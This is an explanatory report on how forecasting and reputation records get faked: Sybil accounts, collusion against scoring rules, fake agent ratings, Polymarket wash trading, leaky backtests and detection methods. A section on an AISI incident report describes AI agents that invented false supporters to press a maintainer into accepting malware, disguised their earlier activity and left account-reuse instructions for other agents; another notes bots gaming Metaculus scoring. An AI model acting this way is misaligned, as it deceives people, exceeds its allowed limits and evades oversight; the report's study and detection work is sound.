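Better scoring formulas can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic competition, one in which the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, can be strictly truthful. In a strictly truthful competition, reporting her true belief would always give a forecaster a better chance of winning than reporting anything else.

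The proof is a counting argument about a single question, with the rivals' forecasts held fixed. Each probability a forecaster could report has one of four results: she wins whatever happens, wins only if the event happens, wins only if it doesn't, or never wins. But she can report infinitely many probabilities, so some of them must have the same result. If 70% and 71% do, a forecaster who believes 70% loses nothing by reporting 71%.

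Their remedy is a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. With n entrants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error, so higher is better. A forecaster's report affects only her own score in this formula. Her chance of winning rises in proportion to that score, so she should report whatever gives her the best expected score, which is her true belief. The table shows each person's chance in the example with Alice, Bob and Charlie.

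| Forecaster | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (50%) | 38.7% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Bob (90%) | 50.7% | 10.7% | 30.7% |
| Charlie (10%) | 10.7% | 50.7% | 30.7% |

Alice now has the best chance of winning, and exaggerating her forecasts would only lower it. But a worse forecaster still wins 61% of the time. With n entrants, nobody's chance under this formula can exceed 2/n, so a perfect forecaster among 100 entrants would win at most one time in fifty. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, under mild conditions, no truthful competition that always favours the more accurate forecaster can favour her more strongly than ELF does.

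With many questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows. Forecasters also have to believe that knowing one answer would not help them predict another, or they may have a reason to misreport.

Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of questions this takes grows roughly in proportion to n log n. If everyone were honest, picking the highest total score would require a number of questions that grows only with log n. They propose a method from machine learning that also needs only about log n questions, because each entrant's chance of winning changes gradually with the scores. But the method guarantees only that sensible forecasters will report something close to their true beliefs.

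### Buying more tickets

The lottery removes the reward for exaggerating, but it does not resist Sybil accounts. If Bob and Charlie belong to one operator, he has a 61% chance of winning against Alice, compared with 50% if he had used a single honest account. Similarly, if one of ten equally good forecasters opens nine more accounts and enters the same forecast on all ten, he has ten of the 19 entries, and his chance of winning rises from 10% to 53%.

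More generally, an operator with k of the n accounts has a combined chance, on one question, of

k/n + [k(n − k)/(n(n − 1))] × (average score of his accounts − average score of the others)

An operator with many inaccurate accounts can beat an accurate forecaster. Against one perfect forecaster, an operator with 99 accounts that are always completely wrong would win the lottery on a given question 98% of the time. If the prize went to whoever won the most questions, the perfect forecaster would eventually come out ahead of each bad account, but this would take a long time, as Frongillo and colleagues show with almost the same example.

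Any competition that treats all accounts alike has the same weakness as ELF. Accounts that submit identical forecasts must have identical chances of winning, so an operator can improve his chances by adding copies. Witkowski and colleagues weren't trying to solve this problem, and they assume that each entrant is a separate forecaster competing for the prize.

One way to remove the advantage is to make forecasters stake money. In a weighted-score wagering mechanism, a participant's profit is

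stake × (own score − average score of all participants, weighted by stake)

Suppose Iris stakes $10 and scores 0.84, and the weighted average is 0.75, so she makes $0.90. If she splits the stake among ten accounts with the same forecast, each makes $0.09 and the total is unchanged. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan, 2016) lists this property, called sybilproofness, among those such mechanisms should have. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) proves that a sybilproof mechanism with certain other standard properties stays sybilproof if the organiser randomly pairs the participants and runs a separate wager for each pair.

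Sybilproof payments don't make the displayed records sybilproof. The operator with 1,024 accounts could stake $1 on each prediction and still get one perfect record. On even-odds questions, his accounts would average a score of 0.5. If the honest participants predicted 50%, scored 0.75, and staked much more than he did, he would lose about 25 cents on each of his 2,046 predictions. The record would cost him about $510, which might be worth paying for a reputation that brings in customers.

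### Collusion between real forecasters

Separate people can also coordinate their forecasts. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that forecasters who disagree can raise their combined reward, whatever the outcome, by agreeing to misreport their beliefs. This strategy, which the paper calls arbitrage, is possible on any yes-or-no question under every strictly proper scoring rule, including the Brier score.

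*Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives an example with three experts who think the chance of rain is 40%, 50% and 90%. If they tell the truth, their Brier penalties add up to 0.62 if it rains and 1.22 if it doesn't. If all three report their average, 60%, the totals are 0.48 and 1.08, which is 0.14 lower either way. This is the copier's advantage again, except that all three are copying their own average. Any shared forecast between 54.6% and 63.7% lowers the total penalty whether or not it rains, so they don't need to find the exact average.

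The expert who believed 90% does worse if it rains, so the others would have to compensate her. That is easy when the reward is money, but a public score can't be transferred, so the scheme is less attractive to three people who each want a good record. One operator who runs three bots with different forecasts doesn't need to compensate anyone.

Combining forecasts is good practice if the operator discloses it. It does harm when the operator presents one combined forecast as three independent ones. A reader who sees three experts each give a 60% chance of rain concludes that they agree, when one of them thought rain was nearly certain. She also can't tell which expert is the best forecaster.

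Relative scores don't prevent arbitrage as long as the group leaves some forecasters out, because its gain comes from them. Chun and Shachter show that with many similar forecasters staking equal amounts, the group's expected gain is largest when it includes half of them. The members don't have to know about the arbitrage. A website could collect people's forecasts, pay each person what that forecast would have earned, and enter the average on everyone's behalf. Whenever its customers disagreed, it would make a guaranteed profit without knowing anything about the question.

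Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that a strictly proper scheme could prevent arbitrage. As Neyman and Roughgarden recount, Freeman and colleagues found one in 2020 that works if nobody may give a forecast too close to 0% or 100%, but it can require enormous payments. Neyman and Roughgarden's own scheme removes that restriction. In its simplest form, with m experts, it pays each one

own score − (m − 1)² × score of the others' average forecast

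For the three experts, the multiplier is 4. Their total reward now depends only on the average of their forecasts, so they get exactly the same total if they tell the truth as if they all say 60%. If they change the average, they lose money under at least one outcome. (This version fails in a rare case involving forecasts of 0%, and the full scheme adds a term to fix it.)

The scheme still allows collusion from which every member expects to profit, as long as the profit isn't guaranteed. Neyman and Roughgarden left open whether any scheme could also prevent this, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) presents mechanisms that do.

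These results protect the total an organiser pays to a group, but someone farming credibility cares about one account and may be willing to ruin the rest. Neyman and Roughgarden's formula could make sabotage more tempting, because it pays each expert for the others' mistakes and multiplies those mistakes by 4 or more.

### Bots that agree because they share a model

Two bots can give the same forecast without any contact between their makers, because they may use the same language model, read the same news service and follow similar instructions. Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 34 of 39 bot makers surveyed from the fall 2025 tournament used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available. In spring 2026, the ten highest-ranked bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version of GPT-5 in their final forecasts, and nine used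 GPT-5.4.

Shared errors reduce the value of agreement. If the errors of n forecasters are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, fifty bots are worth about two. That correlation is only an illustration, since shared models don't reveal how similar the bots' errors are. But some builders clearly think about the problem. The maker of nostreambot, the highest-placed open-source bot in spring 2026, included the model Grok because its forecasts were less correlated with those of his other models.

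Similar forecasts are therefore weak evidence of coordination, and disagreement isn't good evidence that accounts are independent. The operator with 1,024 accounts makes them disagree on purpose and gives every account an exact opposite, so someone looking for suspicious agreement would find none. To tell coordination from a shared model, an investigator would need evidence about who controls the accounts, or signs that one account's forecasts depend on another's.

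### What AI agents have done on forecasting platforms

There appears to be no well-documented case of AI agents selecting a lucky account, sabotaging a comparison group or colluding against a scoring rule on a forecasting platform. The clearest example of someone adjusting forecasts to win a prize is still a human, the winner of the 2017 Kaggle contest. Researchers have measured Sybil feedback in agent registries, but those registries collect ratings rather than forecasts.

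One operator can already run many forecasting bots. Metaculus openly ran more than 60 of the 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament, most of them to compare language models given the same instructions. Bots can also enter some contests alongside people. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which had a $10,000 prize pool, told readers they were welcome to create a bot account. The lack of reported abuse is only weak evidence that none is happening, because a successful operator's accounts would look unrelated.

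Metaculus has caught bot makers exploiting its scoring in a simpler way that needs only one account. Some numerical questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, can only have whole-number answers, but the site accepted forecasts spread over a continuous range. Some makers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, producing a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This raised their scores without showing any extra knowledge of the subject. People could have done the same by hand, but it would have taken a lot of careful clicking. When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to a format for whole-number answers.

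## Fabricated endorsements, activity and results

A track record can contain events that never happened, or that happened only because its owner arranged both sides. The owner can fake other people's approval, the activity that makes an account look experienced, or the results themselves. This differs from running a thousand forecasting accounts, where the operator still has to make real predictions.

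### Ratings of AI agents

The ERC-8004 registries let anyone rate an AI agent except its owner or operator, and an owner can get round that restriction by using another account. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* collected every rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from the registries' launch in early 2026 until May 13, and estimated how many came from Sybil accounts.

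A new account needs a little cryptocurrency to pay the blockchain's fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers found the account that first funded each reviewer, then that account's first funder, and so on back to a common source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even across different blockchains. They didn't count smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as sources, because one contract may pay many unrelated people.

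| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as suspected Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

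On BSC, about 45 flagged accounts supplied nearly all the ratings.

A shared source of money doesn't prove a shared owner. If a company gave each of its customers a few cents to get started, they would all look like one operator. But many of the accounts behaved in ways that are hard to explain innocently. One source on BSC had funded 20 reviewers, who left 21,863 ratings on 312 agents. Nearly three quarters of those ratings were exactly 70, and 6,295 of them arrived within 24 hours. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. That operator had sent the money through a smart contract, so the funding rule alone could have missed them.

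It is less clear that all of this was credibility farming, which should raise scores. The flagged ratings did raise scores on Ethereum, where removing them from agents that also had other ratings lowered the median agent's score by 11 points, and by 15.9 points among agents that listed a usable service. Removing them raised the median score by 9.1 points on BSC and made almost no difference on Base. Flagged reviewers on Base had also rated thousands of agents that didn't link to a description of what they did, so customers were unlikely to hire them. Somebody was mass-producing ratings on BSC and Base, apparently without caring much which agents benefited, and the study doesn't establish why.

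Anyone who relied on an agent's average score would have had another problem, because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero. Capping ratings at 100 would stop this, but an owner could still raise a low average to t by adding

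n(t − m)/(100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90. The median agent in the data needed only one.

The standard's designers never presented the plain average as a measure of trust. They expected users to choose which reviewers to count, with help from outside services that would judge the reviewers. When the study ended, no such layer of services existed.

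Reviewers can attach proof that they paid the agent, but the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 770 ratings included purported proof of payment, and 92.6% of them came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without it. Only 6.2% of Base's reviewers had ever made the type of payment that customers use to pay agents.

These rates don't carry over to platforms for people. Accounts in the registries are nearly free, and a reviewer doesn't have to buy anything first. A shop that accepts reviews only from customers, or a website that checks phone numbers, makes each false review more expensive. There was also little to steal, since the median agent whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents in total. Although the registries rate AI agents, the reviewers may have been simple scripts, which can give the same score thousands of times. People have long bought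 approval without AI, including fake stars for projects on GitHub.

### An agent that invented its own supporters

The evidence is better for what an AI agent did in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

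The most serious case was the attempt, mentioned earlier, to slip malware into a real open-source project. The agent created several false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It was trying to solve the exercise, and AISI's transcripts make its purpose much clearer than Kai Gritun's. But the test was unusually permissive. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Staff hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents did the same in some runs with adequate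 instructions.

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so the 8% figure doesn't measure how often agents generally do this. AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also doesn't know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was fictional. In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) examined how alignment failures, where a model fails to act as intended and respect its limits, contributed to the incident.

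The agent used the false supporters to try to get one piece of code approved, and it doesn't seem to have been building a reputation for later use. Some of its actions would still be useful to someone building one. When a person challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. In another part of the incident, an agent left public messages inviting other agents to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found those accounts and used them. A reader who saw one of the accounts behave consistently over several days might have assumed that one person, or at least one agent, was running it.

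A maintainer who judged the code by how many people supported it could have accepted it. The maintainer caught this attempt, but AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

### Trading with oneself

A long trading history suggests that someone has experience and has risked money. On Polymarket, each trader's profile shows a total volume with a dollar sign, but the number counts shares, which can cost a fraction of a cent each. Someone who buys 100,000 shares at 0.2 cents each spends $200 and adds "$100,000" to the displayed volume. If she then sells them to her own second account and buys them back, the volume keeps rising while she risks almost nothing.

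Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, describe two accounts that passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth 90 times in about half an hour. The accounts stopped after an apparent outsider took the other side of one of the orders. Another account had traded more than a million shares in 33 markets and made a profit of exactly zero.

To estimate how common wash trading was, the researchers looked at every trade on Polymarket's current exchange from November 2022 to October 2025. Wash traders usually sell what they buy so they can reuse the money. Many honest traders do the same, including market makers, who earn small margins by constantly offering to buy and sell. But unlike market makers, who trade with all sorts of people, wash traders trade mostly with each other.

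The method therefore gives each account a starting score, which is the share of its trading volume in markets where it closed out a position (returned its holding nearly to zero). It then repeatedly updates the score using

new score = ½ × starting score + ½ × average score of trading partners

where partners count in proportion to how much they traded with the account. The scores settle down after a few rounds.

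Suppose two accounts always close their positions and trade only with each other. Both start with a score of 1 and stay there. Then suppose a market maker also always closes her positions, but trades only with customers who buy and hold, and who trade only with her. She starts at 1 and they start at 0. Her score settles at 2/3, the average of 1 and 1/3, and theirs settles at 1/3, the average of 0 and 2/3. The method flags a trade only if both accounts score above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff separately for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99, at the point where the suspected accounts trade least with everyone else. The market maker's score is below that range, so the method doesn't flag her trades.

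By this estimate, 24.2% of all shares ever traded were likely wash trades. The weekly figure reached nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% in mid-2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. It also varied widely between markets. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election had one of the highest share volumes in Polymarket's history, with 326.5 million shares traded for only $2.6 million. The method flagged 98.5% of those shares.

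No list of confirmed wash trades exists to check these results against, and Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers called the results estimates and not definitive. Direct transfers of money between accounts provide strong support for the results. The researchers used these transfers to identify a network of 1,028 accounts that had traded $407 million worth of shares, almost entirely among themselves, and had lost only $511 in total. The scoring method flagged 99.9% of the trading within this network without using transfer data.

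The network lost about $1.26 for every million dollars traded, which shows how cheap fabricated activity can be. At the time, Polymarket charged no trading fees and didn't verify its users' identities.

But the traders may not have been trying to gain anyone's trust. Many people expected Polymarket to give away a new cryptocurrency, with more going to its most active users, and Sirolly and colleagues think this encouraged wash trading. The volume could still mislead other people, because Polymarket's home page ranks markets by 24-hour volume and readers often take high volume as a sign that many people stand behind a price. The study doesn't distinguish AI agents from other software or from people, and a short program is enough to pass shares between two accounts.

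### Why another study found so much less

Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, looked at 6.4 million trades in 600 Polymarket markets over four weeks in February and March 2026. In the median market, 0.97% of trading looked like wash trading, and the highest share in any market was 22.2%.

Dubach used a much simpler detector. It flagged a trade if the same account was on both sides, or if two accounts traded with each other and then swapped roles within about four minutes, so that the account whose order had been waiting in the market now accepted the other's order. The same-account test was unlikely to find much, because Polymarket has blocked such trades since April 2023, according to Sirolly and colleagues. The role-swapping test can't detect schemes that involve more accounts. For example, Sirolly and colleagues describe three accounts that traded 63,000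 shares in a triangle within about two minutes. Accounts A and B took opposite sides of a bet, B sold its side to C, and then A and C closed out their positions with each other. The test would miss this because no two of the accounts traded with each other twice.

Dubach therefore calls his figure a lower bound. Even that may be slightly too strong, because two honest market makers in a busy market could swap roles by chance.

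Sirolly and colleagues also tried a quick test on their own data, looking for pairs of accounts that opened and closed positions with each other within three minutes. It flagged 7.5% of share volume, compared with 24.2% for their full method. So a large part of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their different detection methods.

Much of the remaining gap may come from how the studies summarized their data. The 24.2% is a share of all trading, which a few heavily manipulated markets can raise, while Dubach's 0.97% is the figure for the median market. Sirolly and colleagues estimate that fewer than one market in ten had any wash trading, so their median would be zero, below Dubach's. The studies also covered different periods, and wash trading had already risen and fallen sharply before Dubach's began.

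The more elaborate method also misses suspicious trading. It flagged only 12% of the trading in triangles like the one above, and none of the trading among a group of 1,816 accounts whose central account always kept some shares and so never fully closed its position. It also found nothing in the three largest markets, all related to the 2024 US presidential election, because no cutoff separated the suspected accounts clearly enough from the rest. Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, had estimated that about a third of the trading on the election was fake.

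### Staged wins

Activity makes a trader look experienced, but she needs profits to look skilled. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported on winning bets staged with paid people, not AI agents. If a staged bet is purely imaginary, a viewer who looks up the account won't find the trade. A trader can also stage a win with real money by secretly taking both sides of a bet.

Sirolly and colleagues found an apparent example. On May 16, 2025, an account called Mazric bet on a baseball game between the Mets and the Yankees, buying 33,970 shares at 56 cents each. Another account, Therzia, took the other side at 44 cents a share. Both held their shares until the game ended. Mazric had paid $19,023 and received $33,970, a profit of $14,947, and Therzia lost the same amount.

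The two accounts belonged to a cluster of 514 that did 99.8% of their trading with each other. The accounts had each gained or lost an average of $17,134, but together they were ahead by only $1,347. Someone who saw only the winning accounts might have thought they belonged to several skilled gamblers.

Sirolly and colleagues think the purpose was to disguise wash trading, since accounts that sometimes win or lose large sums look more natural. They have no evidence that anyone used the profits to attract followers, but the same trades would also work for that. A bad prediction in a real-money market normally loses money to someone else, but an operator who owns both accounts collects that money himself.

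This makes the scheme with 1,024 accounts much cheaper. If the operator had the accounts bet against each other, one would still end up unbeaten, and he would lose nothing except any fees. In practice he would lose a little whenever a stranger took a bet meant for one of his own accounts. A market could make the scheme harder by charging fees or limiting each person to one account.

### Deleting and backdating predictions

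Someone who can delete wrong predictions needs only one account, not 1,024, to show a perfect record. If she guesses on 20 even-odds questions, she will get about ten right. Once she deletes the others, her page will show ten correct predictions and no errors. An agent could automatically delete each wrong guess as soon as the result came in, but a person with a social media account can do this nearly as well.

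Backdating is even easier if the forecaster controls the website. A blog displays whatever date its owner enters, so she can write a prediction after the event and date it the week before. She can also keep the original date and quietly edit the text, changing "likely" to "almost certain". A screenshot of the old page doesn't prove what it said, because she can edit the screenshot too.

Some systems, such as the ERC-8004 registries, keep withdrawn ratings on record. When a reviewer revokes a rating, the blockchain marks the entry as revoked without erasing it, so an auditor can still find it. The average score, however, leaves revoked ratings out. An agent's owner who persuaded an unhappy customer to withdraw a complaint would therefore get a better score immediately, and someone who read only the average wouldn't know there had been a complaint.

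### Backtests that contain the answers

AI forecasting systems can also get results they didn't earn through backtests, in which they forecast events that have already happened. Developers often use backtests because they get results in an afternoon instead of waiting a year. But the model's training data may cover the events, or its search tool may return an article written afterwards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* calls this problem temporal leakage.

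Suppose a backtest has 100 questions with even odds, and the model has already seen the answers to 30 of them. It gives those answers with certainty and assigns 50% to the rest. Its average Brier score is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175, which is better than the 0.21 that Dan could expect from real knowledge of his questions. It is also perfectly calibrated, because everything it forecast with certainty happened, as did about half of the rest. On new questions its score would be 0.25, the same as for someone who always answers 50%.

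The choice of questions can reveal answers even if the model has never read about the events. Suppose a developer in December 2026 collects questions that already have answers, and one of them asks whether something will happen before 2030. The answer must be "yes", because "no" can't be confirmed until the deadline, three years later. A model could learn to say "yes" to every question with a distant deadline, and it would score well on these questions without being good at predicting the actual future.

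A developer is farming credibility if he knows about the leak and advertises the score anyway, but not if he publishes the wrong result without realising it. Customers would have trouble telling the difference, because the published score would be the same in both cases. A tournament such as Metaculus's avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, though the developer then has to wait for the results.

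### What a timestamp proves

A forecaster can guard against suspicions of backdating by publishing her prediction somewhere she can't change it. If she doesn't want rivals to copy it, she can publish a cryptographic hash of it instead. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and the hash doesn't directly reveal what the file says. After the event she publishes the file, and anyone can run the program to check that the file matches the hash.

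A rival could work out a short prediction from its hash. If the file contained only a whole-number percentage, the rival could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched. She can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file and keeping the string secret until she reveals the prediction.

Dubach used a hash for a related purpose. He wrote down the rule for choosing his 600 markets, ran a program that applied it, and recorded the hash of the resulting list before he began his analysis, so a reader can check that he didn't later drop a market that gave an awkward result. The trades had already taken place by then, so the hash doesn't show that he predicted anything. A hash alone also couldn't rule out that a less scrupulous author had drawn many random samples in private and registered the one he liked best.

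A hash shows that a file existed by a certain time and hasn't changed since, provided that someone other than the author can confirm the time. It doesn't show who made the prediction, how they made it, or whether the result was honest. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, which gives each one a time that traders can't alter, and Mazric's bet was recorded there before the game ended. The public record let researchers connect the accounts, but the timestamp alone would have made the win look more convincing.

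A timestamp also doesn't stop a forecaster from publishing only her successes. She could post hashes of 500 predictions, wait for the results and reveal only the correct ones. Every prediction she revealed would pass the check, and nobody could read the rest. As with the operator who shows off one lucky account, her record is weak evidence unless readers know how many attempts she made.

She can partly solve this by putting all 500 predictions in one file and publishing a single ordinary hash of it. Readers can't check an ordinary hash against only part of the file, so she would have to reveal the bad predictions for them to verify the good ones. (Some more elaborate kinds of hash do allow partial disclosure.) Readers would still need to know that this was her only file, because she could have prepared twenty files with different predictions, published their hashes under twenty names, and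 later claimed only the best one as hers.

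## Detecting farmed records

A forecaster who runs twenty accounts can show customers only the best one, but the website that hosts them can see all twenty. Platforms, and outside researchers where the data are public, can compare accounts and look for patterns that honest users seldom produce. They can look for accounts that act together, test whether a good record could be luck, or estimate whether an AI is behind an account. None of these methods directly measures whether a record overstates its owner's reliability.

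### Do these accounts act together?

GitHub users can "star" a repository to bookmark it or show approval, and programmers and investors often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality. Merchants sell stars, usually in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) introduces StarScout, a detector run on 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024.

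One of the two patterns StarScout looks for is the low-activity signature, an account that stars one repository, does at most one other thing there on the same day, and never does anything else. Many honest people also sign up, star something and lose interest, so StarScout ignores these stars unless a repository has at least 50 of them.

The lockstep signature is a group of accounts that keep starring the same repositories at about the same time. Suppose a group needs only three accounts and three repositories, with each repository getting stars from at least two of the accounts within 30 days. If accounts a and b star repository x in March, b and c star y in May, and a and c star z in July, the group meets this definition, even though no account starred all three repositories and no pair acted together twice. Three friends could easily do this by chance, so StarScout looks for much larger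 groups, with at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, where each repository gets at least 25 stars from the group within 30 days. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so StarScout uses a fast search method that Facebook developed to catch fake "likes", though this method can miss groups.

The two signatures matched 6.0 million suspected fake stars in 26,254 repositories. Some of those repositories were probably innocent, because fake accounts also seem to star famous projects to look normal. He and colleagues therefore kept a repository only if suspected stars made up more than a tenth of its total and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of its new stars. That left 18,617 repositories with 3.81 million suspected stars. In July 2024, the worst month, about one in six of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars was on this list.

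To see how much StarScout misses, the researchers tested it on a known malware campaign involving 847 repositories and 15,672 suspicious accounts. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts. False positives are harder to measure because nobody has a list of genuine stars. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. The figures for accounts were 57% and 4%. Most of the flagged repositories were probably used for some kind of abuse, but GitHub also removes malware and pirated software, so we can't conclude that 90% had bought stars.

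Fake stars didn't help for long. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more genuine stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, about a fifth of the effect of genuine stars. After that, repositories with more fake stars gained fewer genuine ones. These are correlations, and people who buy stars may also run worse projects. Two months would be enough for many buyers anyway, since about 84% of the flagged repositories were active for less than ten days. Most of the flagged repositories that disappeared seem to have been malware posing as pirated programs, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots.

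Hao He and colleagues argue that star merchants can't easily avoid both signatures, because promising quick delivery means they need either throwaway accounts or accounts they reuse for one customer after another. But sellers of Facebook likes have beaten similar detectors by imitating ordinary users, and an AI agent could give each account a more varied and believable history. About 15% of the accounts in the flagged campaigns already looked fairly realistic, with code and repositories of their own, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a real person was behind them.

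An operator who wants thousands of stars still needs thousands of accounts. Each time he reuses the accounts, he adds to the overlap that a detector can find, and if he stops reusing them, he has to recover the cost of each one from a single sale. This constraint is much weaker for an agent that only promotes its own few repositories.

Accounts that act together may belong to different people. If sixty students on a programming course starred the same ten repositories in the first week of term, they would match the lockstep signature exactly. If the repositories had few other stars, they would also end up on the final list.

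### Is this record skill or luck?

On prediction markets, even an account with no connection to any other can have a misleading record, because some traders get lucky. Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School and three colleagues devised a test to separate luck from skill on Polymarket. As Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes it, the test works like this:

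1. Take all of an account's trades and calculate its total profit.
2. For each event it bet on, toss a coin. On heads, leave the bets alone. On tails, reverse them, so that the account sells what it really bought, at the same time, price and size. All bets on one event go together, because someone who bet both that Trump would win and that Harris would lose really made one decision.
3. Calculate the profit of this altered history, then repeat the process until there are 10,000 altered histories.
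4. Find the share of altered histories that did at least as well as the real one. This share is the p-value.

An account with a p-value below 5% is a "skilled winner", and one above 95% is an "unskilled loser". The rest are "lucky winners" if they made money and "unlucky losers" if they didn't.

Suppose Jonas buys 100 contracts at 50 cents each on each of ten events, so he gains or loses $50 per event. If he is right eight times, he makes $300. Someone guessing by coin toss would do at least as well 5.5% of the time, so under the test Jonas counts as lucky. If he is right nine times, the chance of doing at least as well by coin toss is only 1.1%, and he counts as skilled.

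The researchers applied the test to trading by 1.72 million accounts from 2023 to 2025 and classed 3.14% as skilled winners and 29% as lucky winners. High profits were poor evidence of skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat the random benchmark, and that about 60% of the lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

The 3.14% is weak evidence by itself, since up to 5% of accounts that chose sides at random would also pass. The researchers got better evidence by splitting the events at random into two sets. Of the accounts that looked skilled on one set, 44% also looked skilled on the other, when luck alone should have produced 5% at most. A similar exercise with mutual funds gave about 10%. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram credits the 3.14% with most of the markets' accuracy.

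But if the test works exactly as Nechepurenko describes, it can mistake a habit of buying near-certainties for skill. Suppose Clara buys 100 contracts at a fair price of 98 cents on each of ten events. She has an 82% chance of winning all ten and making $20. If she does, reversing any of those bets turns a $2 gain into a $2 loss, so only one altered history in 1,024 does as well as she did. She passes easily and would probably pass again on ten more events, so some of the 44% may be people like her. The problem fades as the record grows, because one loss costs her $98 and she has only a 13% chance of avoiding a loss over 100 events. A better test for short records would assume that each bet had the chance of winning implied by its price. Clara's ten wins would then have a p-value of 82%, which is no evidence of skill.

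A skilled trader may not be a good forecaster. Nechepurenko says the skilled winners could include people who read injury reports quickly, exploit price differences between platforms, or have inside information. Joshua Della Vedova reports, in an abstract reproduced in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, that automated traders picked winners about as often as a coin toss would, yet earned $133 million because they traded at good moments. Human retail traders picked winners 51.3% of the time and lost money. A customer who hired one of those automated traders to predict elections could therefore get poor forecasts.

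Outsiders can run such tests on Polymarket because its blockchain records who took which side of every trade. In many markets, researchers have to guess from price movements whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, checked two standard methods of guessing against the record of 1.2 billion trades. The methods were right 49.8% and 50.5% of the time.

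An agent can choose bets that make its record look more natural, but it can't make an account's luck continue. If an operator picks an account because it guessed correctly on ten even-odds questions, the account has one chance in 1,024 of doing so again on the next ten. New questions are therefore a stronger check than any analysis of the old ones, although they take time and don't show whether a capable agent is honest.

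### Does past profit last, and can followers share it?

Many people act on trading records without testing them. Copy-trading services automatically repeat the trades of someone the customer chooses. *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, a 2026 study of the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, notes that these customers see a trader's headline return and rank but not the risks the trader is taking from moment to moment.

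Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, examined whether following successful Polymarket wallets pays. In October 2026 they tracked 1,101 wallets they had picked as possible "smart money", the traders' term for people who seem to have an edge. Wallets that made a profit one week had 2.63 times the other wallets' odds of making one the next week. For example, if 40% of the other wallets made a profit the next week, 64% of the previously profitable ones would have.

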